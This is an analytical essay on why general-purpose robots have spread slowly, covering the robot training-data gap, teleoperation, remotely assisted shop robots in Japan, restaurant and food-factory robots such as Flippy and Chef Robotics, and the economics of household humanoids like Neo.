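In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) agrees with Levine that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doesn't expect this soon.

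A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings. At that rate, he wrote, a robot with as much training as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

Simulation can supply some of the missing data. It works well for teaching robots to walk or fly, but poorly for teaching them to handle objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet extract precise three-dimensional finger movements from it.

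The 100,000-year figure shows how little robot data there is, but it is a poor forecast of how long collecting enough will take. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a language model, and companies are collecting robot data faster than before. Ambi's parcel-sorting robots recorded 22 years of data in four years. If each robot worked 4,000 hours a year, 44,000 robots could record 100,000 years of data in five years. Factories install more than ten times that many industrial robots every year. But most industrial robots repeat the same motions. Robots that do varied work won't sell in such numbers until they work well, and getting them to work well may require that data.

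Colossus describes the same deadlock but makes the way out look too easy. It estimates that one large collection of robot data would need another 2,300 years of robot time to match Common Crawl, a huge archive of web text. It then says that robots restocking shelves for an hour a night, one in every American Walmart, would collect that much in under two months. Walmart has about 4,600 American stores, so it would take about 12 years, counting a year of robot time as 24 hours a day.

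Physical Intelligence's results suggest that a robot can learn a new chore in one setting without a huge dataset for that chore. Most of the Olympic chores took less than nine hours of new data, because the model had already learned from other robot tasks. But Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards wider use seems to take about ten times as much data. If so, nine hours could become 90 for a range of tables and 900 for a range of homes.

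Patel also suggested to Levine that robots might take as long as self-driving cars. Google began working on those in 2009 and gave convincing demonstrations early on, but took more than a decade to offer a real service. Levine replied that perception is much better now than it was in 2009, and that most chores are more forgiving than driving. You might let a child wash dishes unsupervised, even though a few could break, but you wouldn't let the child learn to drive alone. Robots can therefore start useful work earlier, make mistakes, and learn from them. This argument is good for laundry but weaker for frying food or carrying a hot pan, where a mistake could injure someone.

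Goldberg also wants robots to start work early so that they can collect data, but he doesn't think learned control alone will make them reliable enough. He recommends combining it with conventional engineering, such as calculating the arm's path from geometry, because engineers can test and repair each part separately. Ambi's robots work this way, but they still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when that happens.

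If Goldberg is right, robots will spread one narrow job at a time, starting with jobs like parcel sorting, where a robot repeats the same task with different objects. Better AI would enlarge the market, but robots would reach homes late.

### The teleoperation test

You can check whether a robot's hardware is good enough by letting a person control it. A contributor to the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* used this idea to argue that the missing part is software. If a cheap AI could steer a robot as well as a practised person can, they said, robots would be wildly profitable and there would be billions of them within a few years.

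The first part of the argument goes like this:

1. A person completes a chore by steering the robot, using only the robot's arms and grippers.
2. The person sees and feels only what the robot's sensors report.
3. The robot's body and sensors are therefore good enough for the chore.
4. The person supplied only the control, which an AI could supply instead.

The second premise is often false. Many operators stand near the robot and watch the objects directly, so their success shows that the arms are good enough but not whether the cameras are.

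Even so, robots have passed this test on quite a few chores. The robots in Holson's challenge learned from demonstrations in which a person steered the arms, often hundreds of times per task, so the arms must be able to turn a key, wash a greasy pan and make a peanut butter sandwich. But Holson says operators typically record activities lasting only 10 to 30 seconds. Such short recordings don't show that someone could clean a whole kitchen by remote control in a reasonable time.

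Skilled operators also fail quite often, as the experts who folded shirts in the π0.7 tests did. At an experimental café in Tokyo, a trained barista makes coffee by remotely controlling a robot. Tokyo Updates' *An Experimental Café in Nihombashi where Avatar Robots Facilitate Human Connections* says that the café's robots sometimes lose their bearings and spin in circles, and the connection sometimes breaks down.

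An operator may fail because the controls are awkward or the video is delayed, so a failure doesn't prove that the hardware is inadequate. An AI connected directly to the motors wouldn't have those problems, and it could practise for much longer than a person.

A successful test also leaves questions about speed, price and durability. An operator passes even if loading a dishwasher takes an hour or requires a $400,000 robot, and one successful attempt doesn't show whether the gripper will last for ten thousand more.

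Besides moving the arms, the operator decides which things on the table are rubbish, notices that a pan is hot and knows when it is clean. All this may be most of the problem, though calling it "control" makes it sound minor. The test can show that existing hardware can do a chore, but the contributor's prediction of billions of robots also depends on speed, cost and durability.

### Remote workers in Japanese shops

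Businesses can hire people to help robots remotely, so they don't have to wait for AI with human judgement. If poor judgement were the main limit on sales, robots with human helpers should already be selling well.

Telexistence, a company in Tokyo, makes a robot arm that moves drinks from a storage shelf into a convenience store's fridge. The arm normally works by itself. If it drops a can, a worker in Manila puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to make the arm pick it up, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*.

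About 60 people in Manila watch over the robots, step in about 4% of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*. Both pages rely on the same Rest of World article, so they aren't independent sources. NVIDIA, which supplies Telexistence, reports that the arm restocks more than 98% of drinks without help. In a busy store that restocks 1,000 drinks a day, a 2% failure rate would mean about 20 failures a day.

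Each worker can monitor up to 50 robots, according to RoboHorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025), but the average must be lower. If 60 people each work 40 hours a week and together cover every hour of the week, about 14 are on duty at a time, so each monitors about 21 of the roughly 300 robots. If each robot needs help 4% of the time, a worker with 21 robots is busy about 84% of the time. If the worker had 50 robots, two would need help at any moment, on average.

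This help is very cheap. Sharing the wages of 60 workers among 300 robots gives $50 to $63 per robot per month. Japanese workers would cost several times more. SoraNews24's *Convenience store Family Mart employs its first robot stocker* (2021) links to a story about store-robot pilots in Japan whose pay started at 1,450 yen an hour. That is about $10, or $1,550 for a 160-hour month. (Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* puts the Japanese minimum wage at nearly $2,400 a month, which looks too high beside that.)

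Yet the fleet grew slowly. The original plan was to put robots in 300 of FamilyMart's 16,000 stores, according to South China Morning Post's *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan*. Installation began in 2022. By late 2025, Telexistence had robots in just over 300 stores, some of which belonged to a rival chain, Lawson.

The value of the work may explain this better than the quality of the AI. Suppose a clerk takes four seconds to restock a drink and earns $10 an hour. For a busy store, the monthly figures would be roughly:

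| | Per robot per month |
| --- | --- |
| Clerk's time saved | $330 |
| Remote workers' wages | $50–63 |
| Left to pay for the robot, installation and upkeep | $270–280 |

At a 10% return over eight years, $275 a month is worth about $18,000 today. The robot, its installation and all its upkeep would have to cost less than that. Perfect AI would eliminate the remote workers' wages, which would raise the limit by only about $4,000. A quieter store would save less.

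FamilyMart nevertheless plans to begin putting the robots in all its Japanese stores in 2027, according to *FamilyMart's "physical AI" robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026). If it does, the number of robots will rise about fiftyfold, and the slow years will look more like a long trial than a lack of demand. A shortage of staff could make the robots worth more to FamilyMart than the wages they save. But the plan has had a cool reception. The robot is slow, which matters little if it works around the clock, but it removes only part of the job if store staff still have to fill the shelf it takes drinks from.

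This case is evidence about only one simple job. A remote worker can use the arm behind the fridge to pick up a dropped can, but not to clean the floor or serve customers. A more flexible robot with better AI might be able to do jobs that are worth much more.

Weave and Ultra, whose robots also get remote help, are closer to that kind of test. Weave, which builds robots for homes, said in an account for Physical Intelligence that in February 2026 it was shipping to new customers every week. Ultra was "scaling toward hundreds of deployments" and said its robots could start useful work at an existing workstation within hours, which would avoid much of the usual integration cost. Both companies had small fleets, but they were too new for that to show weak demand.

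Remote help also has drawbacks compared with good AI that could hold back sales. The operator sees a slightly delayed picture, so an object may fall before they can react. In a home, a stranger may be looking through the robot's cameras.

Cost matters even more when a person steers the robot all the time. An operator in Manila who earns $250 to $315 a month for 160 hours of work costs about $1.60 to $2 an hour. If the robot takes five times as long as a person, the operator's wages for work a person could do by hand in an hour come to $8 to $10, about the same as hiring someone in Japan to do it. An equally slow AI could still be worth buying if it cost little to run, so poor sales of fully teleoperated robots would not show that buyers would reject autonomous ones.

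Full remote control makes more sense where the buyer mainly wants to keep people out of danger. Xia says it is already practical for handling munitions and for work in places with biological hazards.

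## How have robots fared in restaurants and food factories?

Restaurants and food factories are the places most like a home kitchen where businesses have spent years trying robots. Food factories now buy thousands of robots a year, but most of the best-known restaurant robots have lost customers, changed owners or disappeared.

### One task for a whole shift

A factory that makes ready meals may run one recipe for hours, with each worker adding the same few ingredients to every tray on a conveyor. A restaurant worker might drop a basket of fries, bag an order, wipe the counter and fetch more cups, all within a few minutes.

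Factory lines run 16 hours a day and each worker handles one to four ingredients a shift, according to Chef Robotics' *100 Million Servings and Counting* (2026). A fast-casual restaurant, where customers order fresh food at a counter, assembles meals for about four hours a day, and one worker handles every ingredient. A robot in a restaurant would therefore work about a quarter of the hours and have to handle far more ingredients.

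Chef Robotics, a San Francisco company, rents AI-guided arms to food factories. Its founder, Rajat Bhageria, told The Spoon, a food-technology site, that he chose assembly over cooking because "one person can cook for 50 people". Somebody still has to portion each of the 50 meals, so assembly takes more labour as output grows. Bhageria has a commercial interest in this argument because Chef sells to factories, but the company first aimed at fast-casual restaurants and then switched, according to Tech and Business' *Chef Robotics reaches 100 million servings milestone with AI-powered food automation*.

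The American food industry installed roughly 3,000 robots in 2025, about as many as electronics or metal and machinery, according to The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). In *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), the IFR credits the country's recovery to food and to industries outside manufacturing. But food accounted for only about 700 of the roughly 3,800 robots by which annual US installations grew from 2024. The food figure also includes arms that stack sealed boxes and never touch food.

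### Chef Robotics and the meal line

Chef's robots do touch food. Each has an arm, cameras, scales and swappable utensils, and fits into an existing line beside human workers. It has to scoop the right weight of an ingredient and drop it in the right compartment of a moving tray.

Factories had tried to automate this with dispensers, machines that each release one ingredient in one way. Bhageria says a dispenser built for one cut of tomato clogs or portions unevenly when the cut changes. Diced chicken varies from day to day in size, colour and moisture. Chef found that simulated and internet data were little use for training models to handle such ingredients, so it used data its robots recorded in customers' factories.

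Chef Robotics installed its first robots in 2022 at Amy's Kitchen, a maker of frozen meals. Its robots' combined total reached 1 million servings in 2023, 50 million in May 2025 and 100 million in April 2026. The total passed 120 million by late July, with robots in nearly 20 factories, according to the company's *The Data Flywheel* (2026).

These numbers sound bigger than they are, because a "serving" is one portion of one ingredient, not a meal. Chef's fleet took about 100 days to go from 100 million to 120 million servings, or roughly 200,000 a day. If a worker places 20 portions a minute, one position on a line that runs 16 hours a day handles about 19,000. At that rate, the whole fleet was doing the work of about ten such positions, though the true figure depends on how fast the lines run. Even so, Chef says it has made more servings than all other food-robot companies combined.

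Chef's customers have had good but uneven results. PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) says that Café Spice, which makes ready meals, doubled or tripled its output per line and cut the excess food in its trays by 67%, while Amy's Kitchen reported a 17% gain in labour productivity. Chef advertises productivity gains of 60%, so Amy's Kitchen, its longest-standing customer, has gained much less than its best one.

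Chef's growth is probably the best evidence in the food business for the capability-gap argument. Factories had the same long shifts, repetitive jobs and wages before Chef arrived, but Chef brought a robot that could handle food that varied. Chef also rents its robots, which spares the factory a large upfront payment, so perception and control may not fully explain its growth.

Chef is now moving towards smaller kitchens. It has signed an airline caterer, a type of business that Bhageria says might make 2,000 to 40,000 meals, and told Food On Demand that it was ready for ghost kitchens, which cook only for delivery. For these and for fast-casual restaurants, Chef is developing a single model that controls the whole task. In a burger-assembly test, researchers added 4.5% more training data, all from the robot's own successful attempts, and its success rate rose from 75% to 91.3%. At that rate,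 a kitchen making 100 burgers an hour would still have to fix nearly nine of them, and Chef itself says that "only 99% reliability is useful".

### Flippy

Miso Robotics, a Californian company, makes Flippy, the best-known restaurant arm. It launched Flippy in 2016 to flip burgers, then moved it to the fryer, because even busy restaurants cook fairly few burgers but many serve fries with almost everything. The arm slides along an overhead rail. Cameras identify the food in the bins, software picks the cooking time, and the arm lowers and lifts the baskets.

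Miso Robotics' Flippy robots can fry food in working restaurants, but hardly any restaurants have one. By March 2026, the robots had cooked more than 5 million baskets, according to Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics’ Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026). In its *Form 1-A POS* (2026), a document for investors filed with the US securities regulator, the company reported 14 Flippys in use at the end of 2025, at the burger chain White Castle and at a business called Insert Coin. Two years earlier, it had reported 17.

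White Castle signed up for Miso's Flippy robots in February 2022. In late 2023 it said it intended to put them in nearly a third of its roughly 350 restaurants, but at the end of 2025 it had at most 13 robots. Miso took its robots out of three CaliBurger sites in late 2024, one of them a temporary showroom. In November 2025 it removed the only Flippy at Jack in the Box, after the two companies agreed to end a long trial.

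The accounts are bleak. These figures come from that document and from Miso Robotics' *Form C-AR*, its annual report for 2025:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $493,000 | $385,000 | $515,000 |
| Cost of supplying and servicing the robots | $1,255,000 | $1,626,000 | $1,427,000 |

Miso Robotics lost $19.5 million in 2025, after research, marketing and other costs. The company says investors have put in more than $130 million, and in its January filing it warned of "substantial doubt" that it could stay in business for another year.

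Miso blames the fall in revenue in 2024 on lost partnerships and on a pause in installations while it designed a new version of Flippy. Its description of that version gives a better idea of what went wrong. The third Flippy is half the size of the second, twice as fast, 70% quicker to install and "far more reliable", so the old one was presumably too big, too slow and broke down too often. Floor space and maintenance were therefore problems for Flippy, and better control might have prevented some of the breakdowns. I still think cost was the biggest problem, but showing that takes some arithmetic.

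### What a fry robot has to save

A fry station staffed by one worker for 12 hours a day, 360 days a year, requires 4,320 hours of labor a year. At $18 an hour, the wages come to about $77,800. At $20 an hour, California's minimum wage for fast-food workers since April 2024, they come to $86,400.

Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet your new robot fry cooks*, that the robot's price was about $5,000 a month, but Sacra's *Miso's Crowdfunded Discipline Advantage* puts it at about $3,000. Miso's accounts fit the lower figure better. If Miso had 14 robots throughout 2025, its revenue was about $3,060 per robot per month.

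By the same division, each robot costs Miso about $8,500 per month. Part of that comes from running a tiny fleet, and would fall if Miso had hundreds of robots. For now, investors are in effect paying for most of each Flippy.

To pay for itself from wages alone, the robot would have to remove this share of the station's hours:

| Monthly fee | Cost a year | At $18 an hour | At $20 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
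| $3,000 | $36,000 | 46% | 42% |
| $5,000 | $60,000 | 77% | 69% |
| $8,500 (Miso's own cost) | $102,000 | 131% | 118% |

At $3,000, the target looks easy to meet if Flippy can handle 90% of the labour at the fry station, as Hull says in QSR Web's *Flippy maker Miso Robotics buys Zume IP to launch pizza automation* (2026). But Rogelberg describes the 90% as a cut in how often staff interact with the machinery. Paid hours wouldn't necessarily fall by 90%, because the person at the fryer also bags orders, fetches frozen food and cleans up.

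Suppose, using invented shares, that frying takes 45% of the worker's time, bagging 20%, restocking 20% and cleaning 15%. A robot that does 90% of the frying would remove about 40% of the worker's hours and save $35,000 a year at the Californian wage. The restaurant would lose $1,000 a year at the lower fee and $25,000 at the higher one.

Even that assumes the restaurant can turn the saved time into fewer paid hours. The robot frees a worker for only a minute or two at a time, so the restaurant can't send the worker home. In quiet hours, one person may already be covering the fryer and another station, so the robot would save no wages. If frying were concentrated in about four hours a day, as meal assembly is in fast-casual restaurants, replacing the worker completely for those hours would save only $28,800.

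On a factory line, paying the same wage for 16 hours a day costs $115,200 a year, nearly all of it for one task. A robot that costs $5,000 a month would need to remove only 52% of those hours to break even.

Robots could save restaurants money on more than wages. Rogelberg reports that replacing an hourly restaurant worker costs more than $2,700, so a robot that made the job pleasant enough to prevent one resignation a year would save the equivalent of 135 hours' pay. Flippy might also waste less oil and food and speed up service. In a release carried by QSR Web, Miso claims over $75,000 a year in new profit per restaurant, citing an "independent validation", and its filing suggests more than $100,000.

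If restaurants could count on that much, White Castle would have little reason to stop at 13. It may have been waiting for the third version, which came out only in 2025. But White Castle has had the robot for nearly four years, so its orders are better evidence of the robot's value than Miso's estimates.

Miso has made its robot as easy to adopt as it can. Hull told Republic, a crowdfunding site, that a restaurant can pay nothing up front, have the robot installed in a few hours overnight and own it when the contract ends. He also told Rogelberg that an arm once cost $80,000 to produce and now costs 80% less. That is $16,000, or about $270 a month over five years, so even a free arm would barely lower the fee.

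Restaurants want to save labour. Labour typically costs full-service restaurants 36.5% of sales, and only 42% of American restaurants made a profit in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Wonder’s Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026). Hull says restaurants can't find enough workers, though fast-food and fast-casual restaurants employ about 2% more people than before the pandemic. Thin profits make owners keen to cut costs but leave them little money for experiments.

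### Sweetgreen's Infinite Kitchen

The salad chain Sweetgreen bought a robotics company, Spyce, for about $70 million in 2021, according to Restaurant Dive. In Spyce's machine, the Infinite Kitchen, bowls move beneath containers that drop in the ingredients each customer ordered, so the machine doesn't need an arm.

Sweetgreen's machine can make 500 bowls an hour, against 30 to 45 for a worker. Few restaurants could sell that many. A restaurant selling 150 an hour at lunchtime would use only 30% of the machine's capacity, but the machine would still do the work of three to five people during the rush. Sweetgreen's chief executive, Jonathan Neman, said that the machine raised restaurants' profit margins and that its orders were "near perfect", according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *Sale Closes for Sweetgreen’s Spyce* (2026).

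In December 2025, Sweetgreen sold Spyce, its robotics unit, to Wonder, a food-hall and delivery company, for $100 million in cash and $86.4 million in Wonder shares. According to BriefGlance's *Sweetgreen Sells Robotics Unit to Wonder in $186M Strategic Pivot*, Sweetgreen had once hoped to automate all its restaurants within five years, but by September 2024 it planned to put Spyce's machine in only about half of its new ones. The article attributes the change to high costs and the difficulty of fitting the machine into small, older sites.

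The terms of the sale suggest that Sweetgreen still liked the machine. It can keep buying Infinite Kitchens at cost plus about 5%, and Neman expected Wonder to bring the cost down by making more of them, according to Restaurant Business. The sale relieved Sweetgreen of the expense of developing them. The company was short of money at the time and had cut 10% of the jobs in its support offices. Its sales at existing restaurants fell again in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of a food-borne parasite outbreak, but recovered in October, according to Fast Casual's *Sweetgreen sales slip again in Q3, October comps turn positive* (2026).

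Cost and floor space slowed the machine's adoption, and weak demand for salads probably forced the sale. Perception played little part. More than 20 Sweetgreen restaurants use the machine, and Wonder plans 50 to 100 installations in 2027. Wonder told Food On Demand that half of its new kitchens would have one from that year. Together, the plans imply that Wonder will open 100 to 200 kitchens in 2027, unless some of the machines go into existing ones, so I'd treat the plans as ambitions.

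### Zume, Kernel and Chipotle

Zume, founded in 2015, wanted robots to make pizzas that would finish baking in vans on the way to the customer. It raised $375 million from the investment firm SoftBank, at a reported valuation of $2.25 billion. It stopped making pizza in 2020 and shut down in 2023.

QSR Web attributes Zume's failure partly to the difficulty of cooking in a moving vehicle, which better perception wouldn't fix. Hull, whose company bought Zume's patents and machines in June 2026, says the technology was "fantastic" but the market "just wasn't there". He has an interest in praising what he bought, but three other pizza-robot companies, Piestro, Basil Street and Picnic, also failed. Pizza is among the most uniform restaurant foods, so these four failures are some evidence that varied food wasn't the main problem. Miso is now looking for a chain to help it develop a pizza robot.

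Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan, used a KUKA industrial arm to prepare dishes. It closed within a year and reopened as a sandwich shop with more people and fewer robots. *How Chef Robotics Produced 80 Million Meals by Mapping Labor Distribution*, an article based on an interview with Bhageria, attributes the closure to the business model. But new restaurants without robots often fail too, so one closure is little evidence of how well robots work in restaurants.

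The pilot at Chipotle, the burrito chain, is harder to judge. Sacra's *Scaling Robots Across Messy Kitchens* lists Chipotle among the chains that ran pilots with Miso. Miso's filing lists tortilla-chip frying as a past experiment, probably the Chipotle project, and says that the company dropped several side products to concentrate on the new Flippy. Miso may therefore have ended the work to save money, whether or not the robot fried chips well. The robot may also have saved little labour, because a cook can fry chips in large batches.

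Chipotle is still interested in speed. Rogelberg mentions a robot that cuts and cores avocados for its guacamole, and Cansler (2026), in *From AI to catering*, names AI, catering and faster lines as the chain's next steps, but neither point shows how well the robots worked.

### Robot.com's kitchen robot

The newest attempt, a wheeled humanoid called R-noid, comes closest to testing the capability-gap argument in a restaurant. Robot.com, which used to make delivery robots under the name Kiwibot, launched it in June 2026. It runs a model from Physical Intelligence. R-noid packs orders, loads boxes and prepares workstations in kitchens and warehouses, according to *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026). A frying robot leaves several of these jobs to the staff.

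Robot.com had fewer than 40 R-noid robots at about a dozen customers, or roughly three each. If even half were in kitchens, they would already outnumber Flippy robots. But the count doesn't show how often people have to help the robots, and a customer with three may still be running a trial. It's too early to know the outcome or to name an obstacle that decided it. It will be more useful to know how many customers renew and how many order more robots for other sites.

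### Which failures could better control have prevented?

In factories, better learned control prevented failures and let arms take over work that dispensers had failed at. Chef's reliability target suggests that further progress would open smaller kitchens to them.

Better control could add a lot at a fry station if it let the same arm do more jobs, but would add little if it only made frying more accurate. In the invented example, a robot that did 90% of the frying, bagging and restocking would remove 77% of the hours and save about $66,000 a year, enough to cover even the $5,000 fee.

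No software would let Flippy do this, because its arm is on a rail above the fryers and can't reach the freezer. A wheeled robot could reach it, but would have to share narrow aisles with people carrying hot food. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that a large machine can make a tight kitchen less efficient, and that restaurants should redesign the whole kitchen to get the full benefit of robots. A robot good enough to work around people in an ordinary kitchen might make the redesign unnecessary, but nobody has shown that yet.

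Better control could also reduce Miso's servicing costs if fewer robots got stuck, though technicians would still have to replace worn parts. The arm would also still need cleaning, because grease builds up on it over a fryer however well it moves. Miso got Flippy certified to the sanitation standards that commercial kitchen equipment has to meet, and it doesn't blame cleaning for its lost customers, so cleaning was probably a running cost rather than the reason they left.

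Sweetgreen's older restaurants were too small and Zume's vans were too unsteady, and better control would not have fixed either problem. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who doubts that restaurant robots will spread widely, told Rogelberg that the question is "economic value" more than technical possibility. That fits Flippy, which can fry food but doesn't save enough money. It fits Chef's history less well, because a technical advance created the economic value.

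## Would households buy a robot that does housework?

A restaurant can compare the cost of a robot with a worker's wage, but most households have no wage to compare it with because they do their own cooking and cleaning. A robot's value to them depends on how much work it saves them and how highly they value their own time.

### How much work there is

Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 73 minutes a day on cooking, washing up, cleaning and laundry in 2025, according to *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, a table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' time-use survey.

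| Minutes a day | Everyone | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing food and drink | 34 | 25 | 41 |
| Cleaning up the kitchen | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Cleaning the rest of the home | 20 | 12 | 27 |
| Laundry | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 73 | 46 | 97 |

These averages include people who did no housework that day. Fewer than one in four did any cleaning outside the kitchen on a given day, but those who did spent an average of 83 minutes on it. The survey counts only a person's main activity, so time spent watching television while the washing machine runs does not count as housework.

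Preparing food takes nearly half of the time, which is awkward for robot makers, because cooking is the household job that robots do worst.

### What the work is worth

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an official value for unpaid household work. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, estimates that when output includes this work, it made up 16% of the American total in 2024. On the same basis, households provided 30% of everything that consumers used, counting the ingredients of home-cooked meals.

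Bridgman treats the household as a firm that sells services to itself at no profit. The value it adds is then whatever it would pay for its inputs:

value added = R·K + W·L

K is the stock of durable goods, such as cookers and cars, and R is the yearly cost of using them. L is the hours worked. For the wage W, the BEA has used the pay of general-purpose domestic workers (*Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts*, 2019).

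The same idea applies to the chores in the table. About 280 million Americans are 15 or older, so 73 minutes a day each comes to about 124 billion hours a year. At $15 an hour, that is about $1.9 trillion. Cleaning outside the kitchen accounts for about $500 billion of it.

Americans spend about $17 billion a year on maid and cleaning services, about 3% of the value of the cleaning that people do themselves. *$17 Billion U.S. Residential Maid Services Industry Continues to Grow*, from the cleaning trade body ISSA, reports that about 22 million American households, or 16%, use such a service, which works out to roughly $770 a year each. That seems low even for a monthly visit, so the $17 billion probably misses a lot of cash paid to cleaners who work alone.

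### Why the large figures overstate demand

Pricing every hour of housework at a domestic worker's wage assumes that people would pay that wage to avoid the work. Most apparently wouldn't, since cleaners are already available and 84% of households don't hire one. Some of these households can't afford a cleaner, some don't want a stranger in the house, and some would rather keep the money. A robot might appeal to those who don't want a stranger, but the others would want a lower price than a cleaner charges.

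The official value also includes a lot of work that a kitchen arm wouldn't do, such as childcare, care of adults, shopping and driving. Bridgman counts tasks that the household could delegate to another person, and a person can do far more than any current robot. Some of the time spent on the chores in the table isn't a burden either, and someone who enjoys cooking on Sunday would pay nothing to have a robot do it.

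However, time-use figures may understate demand, because they record the housework people do, which may be less than they want done. Somebody with a bad back may live with a dirty floor, and many people would change their sheets more often if it took no effort. Tau Robotics, which hires out cleaning robots in San Francisco, is counting on this unmet demand. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said it was aiming partly at people who had rarely or never hired a cleaner, according to Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*.

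Growth in the use of hired cleaners gives that hope some support. ISSA reports that the share of households using them doubled from 8% in 2012, but also that the industry's receipts fall in recessions, when families cut back on luxuries. Bank of America Institute's *Housework* (2025) found that higher-income households were still spending on home services while lower-income ones had pulled back. The first buyers of a home robot would probably be well-off, and many of them already have a cleaner.

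Households that use cleaners could still make up a large market by the standards of robot arms. If one in a hundred of these 22 million households bought a robot, they would buy 220,000, more than a third of the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025.

### What robot vacuum cleaners tell us

Households buy robots for housework when the robots are cheap. Consumer robot sales rose 37% in 2025, according to the IFR release on LiveNews.co.nz, and were more than fifty times the number of industrial robots installed that year. The total doesn't separate vacuum cleaners from lawn mowers or other consumer robots.

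Their success is unsurprising, because a machine with one narrow skill can be worth buying even if it saves very little time. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner costs $300, lasts four years and saves 15 minutes a week. With future time savings discounted at 10% a year, its owner pays about $7 for each hour saved. On the same basis, a $1,000 robot lawn mower that saves 15 hours a year for five years costs about $18 per hour saved. These prices and time savings are invented for illustration.

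These sales show that millions of people will let a robot run around their home, put up with the corners it misses, and set it up without an engineer. They are good evidence for the capability-gap argument's claim that people would pay for robots to do housework, and they refute the idea that households don't want robots.

Robot vacuums are much weaker evidence about whether households would buy a $20,000 machine, which costs about 67 times as much as the vacuum in the example. A disappointed buyer can put a $300 machine in a cupboard and forget about it. A robot vacuum also doesn't handle objects, so its mistakes are usually harmless, whereas a robot that empties the dishwasher will sooner or later break a glass. Someone who owns a robot vacuum has already got rid of one of the easiest chores, so the expensive robot would save them less work.

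### What a $20,000 robot has to save

The break-even rule for factory arms also applies to homes. If a household spends an hour a day on chores and values that time at $15 an hour, a robot that removes 70% of that time saves about 255 hours a year, worth about $3,830. If upkeep costs $1,000 a year, the household saves $2,830 a year. Over five years at a 10% return, each dollar of yearly saving is worth $3.79 today, so the household should pay at most about $10,700 for the robot.

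At $20,000, the robot is worth buying only for someone who values an hour of their time at more than about $25. Transport planners often assume that people value an hour of personal travel time at half their hourly pay. If the same is true of time spent on housework, the buyer would have to earn about $50 an hour, or $100,000 a year.

Better AI alone wouldn't make a robot worth its price to the household that values an hour at $15, because even a perfect robot that did all the chores would be worth only $17,000 to it. Improving a bad robot to a decent one matters more. With a 56% success rate, like Figure's in unfamiliar homes, a robot would save just 12% of the labour under the earlier assumptions about interventions. Here that would be 44 hours a year, worth $660, which is less than the upkeep.

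AI could also increase the hours by letting the robot do more kinds of chores. The next table uses the average hours from the time-use survey and keeps the other assumptions, including the 70%.

| Household | Chores the robot does | Hours saved a year | Value of an hour at which $20,000 pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One adult | Cleaning, washing up, laundry | 166 | $38 |
| One adult | The same, plus cooking | 309 | $20 |
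| Two adults | Cleaning, washing up, laundry | 332 | $19 |
| Two adults | The same, plus cooking | 618 | $10 |

A couple would have to value their time at $19 an hour to justify buying a cleaning robot, but at only $10 an hour if it also cooked. ISSA puts the average income of American house cleaners at $33,000 to $37,600 a year, or $16 to $18 an hour full-time, so the robot that also cooked would save time for less per hour than a cleaner's wage.

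This is the strongest support for the capability-gap argument in the household figures. Cooking takes more time than any other chore and is also the one robots are furthest from doing. Learning to cook would nearly double what robots save. But the estimate assumes that people want to give up cooking, and that a robot could cook for five years without much more upkeep than one that folds towels.

*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) compares the robot's price to that of a decent used car. Millions of households buy used cars, so $20,000 is not an absurd price. But a robot is easier to do without, because a household can keep washing its own dishes, while most people who buy a car have no other practical way of getting to work.

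### Neo: deposits before deliveries

The best-known attempt to sell such a machine is Neo, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It is five feet six inches (168 cm) tall, has a soft body, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge, according to Merritt.

Buyers can reserve 1X's Neo robot for $200, then pay $20,000 for it or subscribe for $499 a month, according to *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, July 2026). Mielnik expected it to reach American homes at the end of 2026. 1X's chief executive had earlier hoped to have Neo in more than 100 homes by the end of 2025, according to a New York Times article quoted by Human Progress, though those robots may have been placed for testing rather than sold.

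A $200 deposit is 1% of the price. It is better evidence of interest than a survey answer because it costs something, but we can't tell from it how many people will pay the other $19,800. Even a completed sale could be a novelty purchase. The number of owners who keep the robot, or renew the subscription after a year, will be far better evidence.

The subscription, at $5,988 a year, makes a trial much less risky. If it covered all upkeep and Neo cut an hour of daily chores by 70%, the household would pay about $23 for each hour saved, a little less than if it bought the robot for $20,000. By ISSA's figures, the subscription would also cost nearly eight times what the average household with a cleaning service pays for it, though a cleaner who comes every other week doesn't do daily chores such as emptying the dishwasher.

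Early customers won't be buying an autonomous robot. Merritt reports that Neo did none of the tasks in a journalist's test by itself, and Mielnik says that operators will control it at first. If a remote worker paid $20 an hour steered one family's Neo for an hour a day, the wages alone would be about $600 a month, more than the $499 subscription brings in. 1X would have to use cheaper labour, limit the help or accept a loss until the AI improved. So sales at $499 would show that people will pay that much to have the chores done, but not that a company can cover its costs at that price.

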